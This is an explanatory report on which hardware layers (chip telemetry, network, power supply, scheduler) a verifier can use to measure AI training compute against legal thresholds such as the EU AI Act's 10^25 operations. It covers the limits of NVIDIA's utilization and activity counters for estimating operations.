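# What each layer of AI computing hardware can measure for governance

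## How a training run uses the hardware

Developers train large AI models on clusters, groups of machines that work together on one calculation. Clusters for the largest models hold tens or even hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The calculation sets the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output for a given input. After training, the developer runs the model to answer requests, which is called inference.

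Training at this scale takes so much equipment that people who propose rules for AI often look to the equipment for evidence. Under one common proposal, a training run that exceeds a threshold number of arithmetic operations triggers a duty to register, report or undergo an audit, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) explain in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute*. Checking such a rule involves an operator and a verifier. The operator owns or runs the chips and controls their software. The verifier is an outsider who wants to know what the chips did, such as a regulator, a treaty inspector or a cloud provider with doubts about a tenant. What the verifier can learn depends on how training uses the machines.

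### The parts of a cluster

The chips are accelerators, processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units, or GPUs, and NVIDIA makes most of these GPUs. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) attributes roughly 80% of accelerator revenue to GPUs. Google designs its own accelerator, the TPU.

NVIDIA's H100, for example, has 132 small compute cores that share the same fast memory, according to *How to Think About GPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google engineers. Each core contains four Tensor Cores, circuits that do little except multiply matrices (grids of numbers). Together, the Tensor Cores can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The chip's general-purpose arithmetic units, which NVIDIA calls CUDA cores, can do about 66 trillion. This design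 suits neural networks because they consist mostly of matrix multiplication.

The fast memory is high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. It holds the model's parameters and the intermediate results of the calculation, and on the H100 it delivers 3.35 trillion bytes a second. Dividing 990 by 3.35 gives a useful number: the chip has to do about 295 operations on each byte it fetches, or its Tensor Cores will sit idle waiting for data. The operations a task performs per byte fetched are its arithmetic intensity. Patel and Singh set out the standard rule, the roofline model, which caps the speed of any task:

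attainable speed = min(peak arithmetic rate, memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

A task above the critical intensity is compute-bound, meaning that the chip's arithmetic speed limits how fast it runs, and a task below it is memory-bound. Multiplying two large matrices is comfortably compute-bound because the arithmetic grows with the cube of the matrix size and the data only with the square, as How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs* explains for Google's chips. Adding two long lists of 32-bit numbers is memory-bound on almost any accelerator because it does only one operation for every 12 bytes it moves.

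Data moves more slowly the further it travels from the chip. Inside a server, eight H100s exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's short-range connection, at 450 gigabytes a second out of each chip. Between servers, they use an ordinary data-centre network (InfiniBand or Ethernet), where the eight chips share 400 gigabytes a second, or 50 each. Per chip, the network between servers is about nine times slower than NVLink, which is itself about seven times slower than the chip's own memory. Newer NVIDIA systems connect more chips over NVLink. *Leveraging high-speed, rack-scale GPU interconnect with NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, by the cloud company Nebius, describes a rack of 72 GPUs that all connect to the same set of NVLink switches. Google instead links each TPU directly to its neighbours in a grid, which can reach 8,960 chips in one generation (the TPU v5p).

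A scheduler decides which machines run which job. When a user submits a program and requests a number of accelerators, the scheduler finds free ones, starts the program on them and releases them when it ends. Kubernetes and Google's Borg do this for ordinary cloud computing, where a data centre runs millions of small jobs. A large training run is one job spread over thousands of accelerators. For jobs of that size, some schedulers also consider where accelerators are in the network, so that those that exchange a lot of data are close together.

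Finally, there is the power supply. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which electricity arrives from the utility at 13.8 kilovolts and a substation steps it down. It then passes through uninterruptible power supplies, which carry the load through short outages, and through distribution units to the racks. The processor itself runs at about one volt. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, according to NVIDIA's datasheet, and SemiAnalysis' *GB200 Hardware Architecture* estimates about 124 kilowatts for a full 72-GPU rack. A rack of conventional processors peaks at around 30 kilowatts. A meter measures the power drawn by everything downstream of it, so a clamp on one GPU's supply cable measures a single chip, and a meter at the grid connection measures the whole site, including cooling.

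### One step of training

Training repeats a short cycle, called a step or an iteration, about once a second in large runs. In each step, the model receives a batch of text and predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) at every position. The program then adjusts the parameters so that the same predictions would be slightly better. Usually, many copies of the model work at once, each on its own share of the batch.

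The step begins with the forward pass, in which the accelerators run the batch through the model's layers to get predictions. This dense matrix multiplication keeps the Tensor Cores busy and pushes power draw close to its limit, while HBM fills with intermediate results that the program will soon need again. If one copy of the model fits on one accelerator, the network carries little traffic. Frontier models are far too large for that, so the chips that share a copy must pass intermediate results to each other throughout the pass, preferably over the fast links.

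The backward pass comes next. The program measures how wrong the predictions were, then works back through the layers to compute a gradient for every parameter. The gradient shows how the error would change if that parameter changed. This pass is also mostly matrix multiplication, and it looks much like the forward pass at the chip and in the power supply.

Each copy of the model now has gradients from only its own share of the batch, and the copies have to combine them before any can continue. They do so with a collective operation, a data exchange among a whole group of chips. There is one gradient per parameter, so a model with 70 billion parameters produces 140 gigabytes of them in a 16-bit format at every step. The network is now at its busiest, and the Tensor Cores are almost idle. Some of the adding happens off the accelerators. NVIDIA (2022) notes in its description of the H100 that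 the company's newer NVLink switches can sum the values as they pass through.

Jensen and colleagues report that an H100's power draw falls by 80% almost instantly during this exchange, and calculate that a job on 50,000 GPUs might drop from 35 megawatts to 7. According to *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026), the swing is this large because every accelerator must finish its share before any can start the next step. The power draw of thousands of chips therefore rises and falls together, and the fluctuations never average out. The compute-heavy part typically takes up 55 to 80% of each cycle, according to *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025).

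The step ends with the optimizer update, which uses the gradients, and usually running averages of earlier gradients, to change every parameter by a small amount. This takes only a few operations per parameter, but the chip has to read and rewrite all of the parameters, so the update is memory-bound. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the current of a single GPU and describe the update as quieter than the two passes before it. Copies of the model do not need to exchange data during the update, because each one applies the same summed gradients.

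The scheduler records a training run only as one job on a fixed set of machines, and its records change only when the job starts, stops or fails. The job also pauses every so often to save a copy of its state, called a checkpoint, to storage, so that the run can restart from there if a machine breaks. Power draw falls during these pauses too.

The rhythm is regular but not exact. Since each step waits for the slowest GPU, one faulty part slows the entire run. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) lists the usual causes of this variation. Overheating chips and congested links can cut throughput by tens of percent for seconds to hours, and normal daily temperature changes shift it by another 1 or 2%.

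### How inference differs

Inference uses only the forward pass, so there are no gradients to exchange and the parameters don't change. It involves two quite different kinds of work.

The first is prompt processing, or prefill. The model takes in the user's whole prompt at once, so the chip multiplies large matrices by large matrices, as in training's forward pass. Arithmetic speed is generally the limit, though this depends on the hardware. *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024) estimates that an A100, the H100's predecessor, spends 67% of its matrix-multiplication time in this phase on work limited by arithmetic speed when it handles one prompt, and 96% when it handles sixteen. For the H100, whose arithmetic improved more than its memory did, the paper finds that memory is the limit even in this phase.

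The second stage is token generation, or decode, in which the model produces its answer one token at a time, with each token depending on the ones before it. For every token, the chips must read all the parameters from memory and use each one once. How To Scale Your Model gives the example of a model with 200 billion parameters running on 32 TPUs. At 16 bits each, the parameters take up 400 gigabytes, or 12.5 gigabytes per chip. Loading them takes about 10 milliseconds, so each token takes at least that long. The arithmetic for a token is about two operations per parameter, which the same chips could finish in roughly 0.05 milliseconds at peak speed. For a single user, the arithmetic units would therefore be idle more than 99% of the time.

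Operators narrow this gap by serving many users in one batch, so that each load of the parameters produces a token for every user. But each conversation needs its own key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for all the text so far so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. The chip rereads this cache for every token. For Llama 3 70B, an open model with 140 gigabytes of parameters, Patel and Singh calculate that the cache takes 1.3 gigabytes at a length of about 4,000 tokens and 43 gigabytes at 128,000. They conclude that the attention part of the model, which reads the cache, stays memory-bound during generation however large the batch is.

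Data centres commonly run the two phases on separate machines because the phases strain different parts of the chip, according to *HyPAIC* (2026). A machine that only processes prompts therefore mainly does dense matrix multiplication, as a training machine does, but without the backward pass, the gradient exchange or the update. Unlike training, inference doesn't stop the whole cluster together once a second, because requests arrive when users send them and serving software adds and removes requests at every step.

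### Number formats and peak performance

A chip's peak performance is the number of operations it would do each second if every unit worked on every clock cycle. The peak depends on the format of the numbers, so one chip can have several.

A number format sets how many bits the computer uses for each number. The standard fp32 uses 32 bits, fp16 uses 16, and int8 stores only whole numbers in 8 bits. NVIDIA's tf32 reads 32-bit numbers but keeps only 19 bits of each for the multiplication. Shorter formats are less precise, but their multipliers are smaller, so more of them fit on a chip, and each byte of memory traffic carries more values. For maximum speed, NVIDIA advised A100 users to train mostly in 16 bits and use fp32 where the calculation needs it.

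The A100's datasheet, from NVIDIA (2021), shows how far the peak moves:

| Format | Bits in the multiplication | Peak (trillion operations a second) | Peak with sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 32 | 19.5 | none |
| tf32 | 19 | 156 | 312 |
| fp16 | 16 | 312 | 624 |
| int8 | 8 | 624 | 1,248 |

Anyone can calculate these figures from the chip's layout, which NVIDIA (2020) published when it launched the A100. Fp32 operations run on 6,912 CUDA cores. Each core does one multiply-add per tick, which by convention counts as two operations, and the clock runs at up to 1.41 billion ticks a second. Multiplying those three numbers gives 19.5 trillion operations per second. Fp16 operations use the Tensor Cores, which complete 1,024 multiply-adds per tick in each of the chip's 108 compute cores, and the same calculation gives 312 trillion. The int8 rate is double the fp16 rate. Strictly, int8 operations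 are not FLOP (floating-point operations), because int8 numbers are integers.

An A100 running at peak speed for an hour would complete about 7 × 10^16 operations in fp32 or about 2.2 × 10^18 in int8, 32 times as many.

Sparsity, in the last column of the table, is a feature that doubles the rate when half the entries in a matrix are zero in a fixed pattern, because the chip skips them. It suits inference on a model that the developer has already pruned. In 2020, NVIDIA described its use in training as a matter of active research. The dense figures are the right ones for a training run, but datasheets don't always feature them. The H100's datasheet gives 1,979 trillion operations per second for fp16, with an asterisk, while the dense rate is about 990 trillion. A real run falls short of even the dense peak whenever its arithmetic units wait on memory or on other chips.

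A verifier could take readings at four layers of this system: the chip, the network between chips, the power supply and the job scheduler. The verifier has to use these readings to establish three things. Run size is the total number of operations used to train one model. Cluster membership is the set of chips that took part in that run. Workload type is what a chip is doing at a given moment, whether training, inference, other computing or nothing.

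## What rules ask to have measured, and when a reading is direct

Each compute threshold now in law is a total number of arithmetic operations used to train one model. None is stated in terms of power draw, network traffic or anything else a sensor reports, so a verifier has to translate the rule into quantities that hardware can measure.

### The thresholds

The lowest threshold in force is in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page as it stood on 27 July 2026. The model then counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. Ten thousand H100s running non-stop at their 16-bit peak would need about twelve days to do 10^25 operations.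 The Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, and it can change the threshold.

The number dates from 2023. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to exceed it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

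California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, counting any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26 but takes effect on 1 January 2027.

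US Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, had earlier used the same number. It required developers to tell the federal government about any AI system that took more than 10^26 operations to train (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes how the order also required reports from providers with clusters above 10^20 operations a second and 100 gigabits a second of networking. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

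### Which operations count

Two developers can do identical work and get different totals if they count different operations. California's wording covers integer arithmetic, which matters because an A100 is fastest at int8 work, while Article 51 refers only to floating-point operations. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission (2025) tells providers to count all operations equally, whatever the precision, so an 8-bit floating-point operation counts the same as a 32-bit one.

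The Commission's general rule is that providers should include all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. This covers fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, and generating synthetic data (training material that a model produces), unless the data is public. Rejected samples also count, so a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to include the computation for all 100. If a developer merges several models or starts from existing parameters, the computation used to produce those parameters counts too.

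Providers may leave out evaluations, failed experiments, the generation of publicly accessible synthetic data, and auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a main model's answers during training. The most consequential exclusion probably concerns distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate another. The parent model's training doesn't count, even if it took far more computation than the imitator's. Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos that lists distillation among the loopholes in compute thresholds.

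These rules apply when a provider is checking whether its model has crossed the systemic-risk threshold. For other general-purpose models, the Commission counts only the computation that directly contributes to parameter updates. The same model can therefore have two correct compute totals under one document.

The EU total covers work done before deployment, whether it took three weeks or two years, and may include work that another company did on its own machines. A company that fine-tunes another company's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If it can't know the original figure for a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

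The Commission also lets providers choose any estimation method, as long as, in their best judgement, the estimate is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 operations could therefore have used as many as 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, and still have met this standard. Ansari points out that compute rules in the EU and the US have relied on figures that developers report themselves, and that no jurisdiction has set up an independent technical way to check them.

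### The three quantities and what they are easily confused with

Run size is the total number of operations, in FLOP, done by every chip that worked on the model. The old US threshold for clusters was a rate, in FLOP/s, and a cluster's rate doesn't determine the size of the runs done on it. A cluster at the 10^20 FLOP/s threshold has about 101,000 H100s, counted at their 16-bit peak, and could do 10^26 operations in under twelve days, but its owner might never train a large model on it. Ten thousand H100s fall far below the threshold and would still reach 10^26 operations in about four months.

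A chip also does more operations than the algorithm needs. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results during the forward pass and recalculating them during the backward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so recalculating everything adds about a third to the work of a step. A counter on the chip would include these extra operations, but the Commission lets providers leave them out. Crashes also add to the count, because a run that restarts from a checkpoint repeats the steps since the last save. A counter on the training chips would miss the operations used to generate private synthetic data on a different cluster, but those do belong in the EU total.

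Operators may replace faulty machines during a run, so a full record of cluster membership includes the times when each chip took part. O'Gara and colleagues call membership the cluster configuration and consider it useful for checking claims about how much computation a run used. Being on the same network is weaker evidence that chips worked on the same run, because 20,000 GPUs on one network can host a single run or a hundred small ones.

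A training run can also span more than one network. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents, over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small compared with the largest ones. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, nevertheless makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers can split large runs across data centres with little loss of efficiency. If that were so, the number of chips in any one building would be a poor guide to the size of a run.

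A job's label may not match its workload type, because someone can submit a job labeled as a weather simulation and run anything the machine supports.

Correctly identifying a workload as training or inference doesn't determine whether it counts toward a legal threshold. Generating synthetic data and running an evaluation are both inference, but the EU total can include synthetic data generation and doesn't include evaluation. Training a reward model involves the same forward and backward passes as training the main model, but providers may exclude it. Reinforcement learning alternates between inference and training within one job, as the model generates answers and the program then adjusts the model's parameters according to the answers' scores.

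### Measured, declared and inferred quantities

Three terms help separate what a reading shows from what people conclude from it. A quantity is measured if the sensor itself counts it, declared if somebody typed it in or reported it, and inferred if it is calculated by combining other readings with a model of how workloads behave. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses "declared" in the same sense.

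A power meter measures energy directly. If an H100 draws 700 watts for an hour, the meter records 2.52 million joules, without any assumption about the software. To infer the number of operations from that reading, the verifier needs to know how much energy each operation took, which depends on what the chip was doing. The same energy could have gone into 16-bit matrix multiplication, into 32-bit arithmetic with far fewer operations, or partly into moving data.

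A scheduler's log mixes measured and declared data. The scheduler measures how long it allocated chips to a job, but not how much the job used them. A job can hold a chip for ten hours and leave it idle for nine. The job's name, project and stated purpose are declared by the person who typed them. Because they appear in the same log as the allocated hours, readers can easily give them the same weight.

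A verifier can sometimes get a useful limit without modeling the workload. Multiplying allocated hours by the chip's peak rate gives a ceiling on the operations it could have done, provided the verifier uses the peak for the fastest number format. Turning that ceiling into an estimate requires assuming how busy the chips were. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a model's documentation mentions 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s, and the Commission assumes that the chips ran at 50% of their peak to arrive at 6.5 × 10^23 operations. The hours are declared, the peak rate is a specification and the 50% is an assumption, so nothing in the estimate is a measurement. A scheduler's log could supply measured hours, but someone would still have to justify the 50%.

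A measured quantity can still be wrong, since a meter may be badly calibrated or may take readings too rarely to catch short changes. A cryptographic signature doesn't turn a declared quantity into a measured one. It can show which device issued a record and that nobody has altered the record since, but a job label in the record is still something a person typed.

### Who controls the sensor

A verifier also has to ask who could change a reading before it arrives, which depends more on who owns the machines than on the type of sensor.

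In the tenant case, the operator rents chips from a cloud provider. The tenant controls the software on the chips, and the provider controls the building, the network between machines and the system that allocates the machines. The provider can therefore take some readings that the tenant cannot alter, and it already keeps many of them for billing. In the owner case, the operator has the chips in its own data centre and controls almost every sensor there.

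| Reading | What the sensor counts | What a verifier would have to infer | Control in the tenant case | Control in the owner case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip telemetry | Activity, memory use, power | Operations by the algorithm, workload type | Often the tenant, if it rents whole machines and installs its own drivers | Operator |
| Network counters | Bytes through each port | Which chips shared a run | Provider | Operator |
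| Power meter | Energy | Operations, workload type | Provider | Operator, except for the utility's own meter |
| Scheduler log | Chips and hours allocated | How much the job used them | Provider, but the tenant may run its own scheduler on the chips it rents | Operator |

Google is a provider to its cloud customers and an owner when it trains its own models, so a regulator could rely on Google's records for a customer's run but would need other evidence for its own. Executive Order 14110 relied on cloud providers to identify and report relevant training, and Ansari notes that nobody has tested how accurate such reports are when a customer tries to hide something.

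Provider records don't cover machines that an operator owns, or a run that a customer splits between several providers. Baker and colleagues split verification into two tasks, checking that the declared uses of large-scale compute are what the operator claims and checking that there are no undeclared uses. Good sensors in known data centres help with the first task and part of the second, but they can't reveal a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about. How far an owner could falsify readings from the sensors it controls depends on hardware security and cost.

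### How ready the methods are

Ansari rates 20 hardware-level methods on a four-point scale. A method is "currently deployable" if working systems or functional prototypes exist, and "near-term" if it needs engineering but no fundamental research. It "requires R&D" if it is plausible but has no working prototype, and it is "speculative" if it is only a concept. The ratings come from a review of published work rather than new tests, and Ansari took the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

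Ansari gives cloud providers' records the top rating. Power monitoring gets the same rating, but only for coarse detection, such as noticing that a large cluster exists. Using it to recognise AI work specifically is rated near-term and requires other signals. Workload classification, in which software uses readings to sort jobs into types, is rated deployable where the operator cooperates. It is rated only near-term against operators who disguise their work, because no one has systematically tested classifiers against deliberate evasion.

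Metering on the chip, which would count operations directly, gets the third rating, "requires R&D". Current chips already have performance counters, but none that a verifier can trust when the operator owns the machine. Ansari considers adapting those counters the cheapest way to build a meter, but also the weakest against an adversary, because their designers meant them for debugging and left them accessible through firmware. Proposals for a trustworthy counter include thousands of small security circuits on each chip and a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such a mechanism, and another four years before enough chips would have it.

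The 2025 literature is more pessimistic about current capabilities. Baker and colleagues expect operators to be able to get around both on-chip features and external sensors until research makes substantial progress. One of the open problems they list is predicting how much power a workload should draw. They consider methods that depend on people, such as whistleblower programmes and interviews, closer to ready but of uncertain effectiveness. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after about five years of serious effort.

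Most of the difference from Ansari's top ratings comes from different assumptions about the operator. Ansari's rating for workload classification assumes an operator who cooperates, while Baker, Harack and their colleagues consider a state that owns the machines and is determined to cheat. On treaties between states, Ansari reaches a similar conclusion to theirs, that the methods verification needs most, including on-chip metering, are also the least mature.

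## What the chip records: operations and memory traffic

NVIDIA's tools measure activity on its data-centre GPUs at three levels of detail, and only the most detailed counts operations. The NVIDIA Management Library (NVML) gives basic readings such as power and memory use. The Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) gives the share of time that particular circuits were busy. Kernel profilers count instructions, but they slow the workload so much that operators use them only for debugging.

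| | NVML | DCGM activity counters | Kernel profiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Per cent, megabytes, watts, degrees, megahertz, megabytes a second | Fraction of cycles or of time; bytes a second for links | Events per kernel, such as instructions or bytes loaded |
| Sampling | Once a second is typical | Once a second by default, ten times at most | Every kernel it profiles |
| Slowdown | None measurable | Low | 13 to 54 times as long in the case most often cited |
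| Missing | Which circuits were busy | Number format, clock speed, the program responsible | The model and the purpose of the job |

### Basic telemetry

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) lists nine NVML readings available on every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016. They are GPU utilization, memory utilization, memory in use, power, temperature, the clock speeds of the compute cores and memory, and the traffic in each direction over PCIe, the link between a GPU and its host computer. Rahman and Tajdari used these readings to train a classifier that distinguishes ML training from other work.

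NVIDIA specifies little about the accuracy of its chips' power readings. Kimpson and colleagues note that it states an accuracy of ±5% only for its Fermi and Kepler chips, which date from 2010 and 2012, and states none for the energy counter on the A100. That counter adds up the energy the chip has used since its driver last loaded, so reloading the driver resets it to zero.

None of the nine readings is a number of operations. GPU utilization looks like the nearest substitute, and it is a poor one.

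### Why GPU utilization is not work done

A kernel is a program that the host computer launches on the GPU, such as a single matrix multiplication. GPU utilization is the fraction of time in which at least one kernel was running, according to *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* by Cankur, Austin and colleagues. An A100 has 108 compute cores, but a kernel that used only one of them would still produce a reading of 100%.

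DCGM has a better measure called SM activity, named after the streaming multiprocessor, NVIDIA's term for a compute core. It averages over all the cores, so the same kernel would register below 1%. But it counts a core as active whenever the core holds a group of threads, even if they are only waiting for data from memory. NVIDIA's *Profiling* documentation therefore describes a value of 80% or more as necessary but not sufficient for effective use of the chip.

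An A100 generating text for a few users spends most of its time waiting on memory. Its readings might be 100% GPU utilization, 90% SM activity, 75% memory activity and 10% activity in the Tensor Cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic. Judging how hard the chip is calculating requires the Tensor Core reading.

Composite scores are even harder to interpret because they also depend on how the counters are weighted. The Kempner Institute's *Workload Classification & Health States* describes a monitoring dashboard that combines four counters into a "Real Utilization" score. From the same counter readings, the chip in this example scores 60% with the default weights for AI and 76% with the preset weights for scientific computing. A verifier has to find out which counter a utilization figure came from before using it.

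### Activity counters

DCGM has one activity counter for the Tensor Cores, one each for 64-bit, 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic outside them, and one for the chip's fast memory (HBM). Each gives the fraction of clock cycles in which that circuit was active. The tensor counter, not the 16-bit one, records 16-bit matrix multiplication on the Tensor Cores. The 32-bit counter also includes integer instructions.

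The values are averages over an interval. At the default rate of one reading a second, each value averages over about a whole training step, since large runs complete about one step a second. At the fastest rate, one reading every 100 milliseconds, the drop in tensor activity during the gradient exchange should be visible. Perlmutter, the US government supercomputer that Cankur and colleagues studied, takes a reading only every ten seconds. With sampling that slow, a verifier loses the detail but not necessarily the total, because a ten-second average still includes the activity in every second.

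That reasoning holds only if the counter runs for the whole interval, and some don't. NVIDIA explains that on Ampere chips (the A100's generation) and older ones, some groups of counters share the same hardware, so DCGM cannot read them together. It switches between them and estimates each from samples. At high sampling rates this switching produces zeros, so a zero in the log may mean that DCGM was reading other counters at the time.

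Collection can also stop for legitimate reasons. The counters conflict with NVIDIA's debugging tools, so a developer has to pause DCGM before using them. The pause applies to every GPU that the same DCGM service manages, and the log shows blanks until someone resumes collection. Anyone adding up activity over a three-month run would need a rule for filling these gaps.

Clearly faulty readings seem to be rare. Cankur and colleagues found physically impossible values, such as utilization above 100%, in fewer than one record in a million. The readings don't identify the job, however. On Perlmutter they came with a time, a machine and a GPU number, so the researchers had to match them against the scheduler's log to find out which job was running.

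### From activity to operations

An activity reading becomes a number of operations when someone multiplies it by the chip's peak rate and by the time:

operations = activity × peak rate (for the format and clock speed in use) × seconds

Cankur and colleagues use this method to estimate arithmetic rates on Perlmutter. The counter measures activity but does not record the number format, which affects the peak rate, so the arithmetic rate is inferred.

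An example in NVIDIA's documentation can be used to check the formula. DCGM comes with a load generator, a program that puts a known load on a GPU. On an A100 running 16-bit matrix multiplications, the generator reported about 253 trillion operations a second, while DCGM showed tensor activity of about 93%. The A100's 16-bit peak is 312 trillion operations a second, so the formula gives 0.93 × 312, or about 290 trillion. That is 15% too high, even though the format is known and the load is very simple.

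One possible cause of the gap is a slower clock. The figure of 312 trillion assumes 1.41 billion ticks a second, and a chip slows its clock when it gets hot or reaches its power limit. If the clock explained the entire gap, the chip would have been running at about 1.23 billion ticks a second. NVML reports the clock speed, so a verifier who logs it alongside the activity can correct for this. The Kempner Institute's dashboard treats 93% activity as full saturation, but rounding 93% up to 100% in the calculation would give 312 trillion, which is 23% too high.

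The format matters far more. The same 93% reading gives very different totals for one hour of work:

| Format assumed | Peak (trillion operations a second) | Estimated operations in an hour | Error against the load generator's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| tf32 | 156 | 5.2 × 10^17 | 43% too low |
| fp16 (correct) | 312 | 1.0 × 10^18 | 15% too high |
| int8 | 624 | 2.1 × 10^18 | 129% too high |

If a developer trains a model in fp16 with 1.8 × 10^25 operations, a verifier who has a perfect activity log but assumes tf32 would calculate 9 × 10^24 and wrongly conclude that the model was under the EU's threshold of 10^25. The 15% discrepancy in NVIDIA's example is within the 30% margin that the European Commission allows providers, but this 50% error is not.

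Real training also mixes formats, usually doing the big matrix multiplications in 16 or 8 bits and some other steps in 32. Misjudging the 32-bit work outside the Tensor Cores changes the total only slightly, because its peak rate on an A100 is one-sixteenth of the fp16 peak. The verifier mainly needs to know the format of the matrix multiplications, which the operator can declare or a profiler can show.

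### What memory traffic adds

The memory counter allows the same calculation for bytes. Cankur and colleagues multiply memory activity by the chip's peak memory bandwidth to estimate how many bytes it moved each second. Dividing the arithmetic rate by this figure gives the arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte:

operations per byte = (arithmetic activity × peak arithmetic rate) ÷ (memory activity × peak memory bandwidth)

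They then compare the result with the chip's balance point, the ratio of peak arithmetic rate to peak bandwidth that separates compute-bound from memory-bound work. The 40-gigabyte A100 moves up to 1.555 trillion bytes a second, so its balance point for fp16 is about 200 operations per byte. The text-generating chip from the earlier example, with 10% tensor activity and 75% memory activity, performs about 27 operations per byte and is clearly memory-bound. A chip with 80% tensor activity and 30% memory activity performs about 535.

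The peak rates appear in both the estimate and the balance point, so they cancel, and the comparison comes down to whether arithmetic activity is higher than memory activity. A verifier who has the wrong number format or clock speed will therefore miscount operations but can still classify the work correctly as compute-bound or memory-bound. NVIDIA states that memory activity peaks at about 80% in practice, which means a chip with saturated memory will show about 0.8 instead of 1. Arithmetic activity therefore has to be about 1.25 times memory activity before the work counts as compute-bound, and readings near that ratio are ambiguous.

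Simpler rules can give the opposite answer. The Kempner dashboard labels a GPU memory-bound only if its memory activity is at least 50% and its SM activity is below 50%. The text-generating chip has 90% SM activity because its cores hold threads that are waiting for data, so the dashboard labels it "compute-heavy".

Cankur and colleagues classified 81% of the 75,703 jobs that ran on Perlmutter in one month as memory-bound rather than compute-bound. Perlmutter serves scientists, so the share may be different in an AI company's data centre. They also found that memory-bound jobs tended to use more energy than compute-bound ones for a similar number of GPU-hours, which suggests that neither GPU-hours nor energy is a reliable stand-in for operations.

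The ratio of operations to memory traffic is good at separating token generation, which is limited by memory bandwidth, from dense matrix work. It is much less useful for separating training from prompt processing, since both multiply large matrices. The Kempner dashboard labels both training and large-scale inference "tensor-heavy compute". Memory traffic can also expose an artificial load. In NVIDIA's example, the load generator kept the Tensor Cores at 93% with no visible memory traffic. A chip training a large model can't do this, because it has to fetch parameters and intermediate results from HBM.

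### Kernel profilers

A profiler reads hardware counters for each kernel separately. NVIDIA's profiler, Nsight Compute, can supply data that the activity counters lack, including the number of arithmetic instructions of each kind. According to Yotta Labs (2026), a company that rents out GPUs, Nsight Compute replays kernels outside their original context. Replaying lets it collect more counters than the chip can read in one pass, but each replay takes extra time. Nsight Compute also identifies the work only by the kernel's name, which may be as uninformative as "matrix multiply".

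Rahman and Tajdari's paper cites the usual figure for the overhead, 1,200 to 5,300% added running time, as an argument for using NVML instead. The figure comes from Wave, a system that Xu, Gong, Liu and colleagues published in 2026. Wave uses 24 Nsight Compute counters to check whether a running model is as large or as small as its operator claims. With this overhead, work takes 13 to 54 times as long, so even at the lower figure a three-month training run would take more than three years.

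However, the figure applies to one design. The overhead test in the published code, sept-usc's *Wave* on GitHub, times inference on an H100 and two gaming cards, but not training. Collecting fewer counters would slow a job less. Tools that record only a timeline of events typically slow a job by 10 to 20%.

A verifier could profile only a sample of steps, because training repeats nearly the same step many thousands of times. Profiling one step in 10,000 would add only about half a per cent to the running time, even at the 54-fold slowdown. The counts from that step would show the format and the number of operations, and the activity counters could cover the other steps. This works only if the operator runs the same program in those steps.

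### AMD and Google chips

Similarly, AMD's data-centre GPUs have a basic interface, AMD SMI, that reports activity, power, clock speeds and memory use, and a profiler that reads detailed counters. Some of these counters record matrix operations separately for each number format, which NVIDIA's tensor-activity reading does not do.

Customers who rent Google's TPUs get fewer metrics. Google Cloud reports memory use, the share of time the chip was working, the share of memory bandwidth in use, and TensorCore utilization, which Google calculates as the operations the chip performed divided by the most it could have performed over the same period. TensorCore utilization is closer to a measure of work than NVIDIA's GPU utilization, but converting it to a total number of operations still requires the chip's peak rate.

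### Counters under confidential computing

In confidential computing mode, a chip encrypts and isolates a customer's data and code so that even the machine's owner can't read them. The chip can also produce an attestation, a signed statement about its identity, firmware and settings. NVIDIA has supported this mode since its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and its *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* list support for the newer Blackwell B200.

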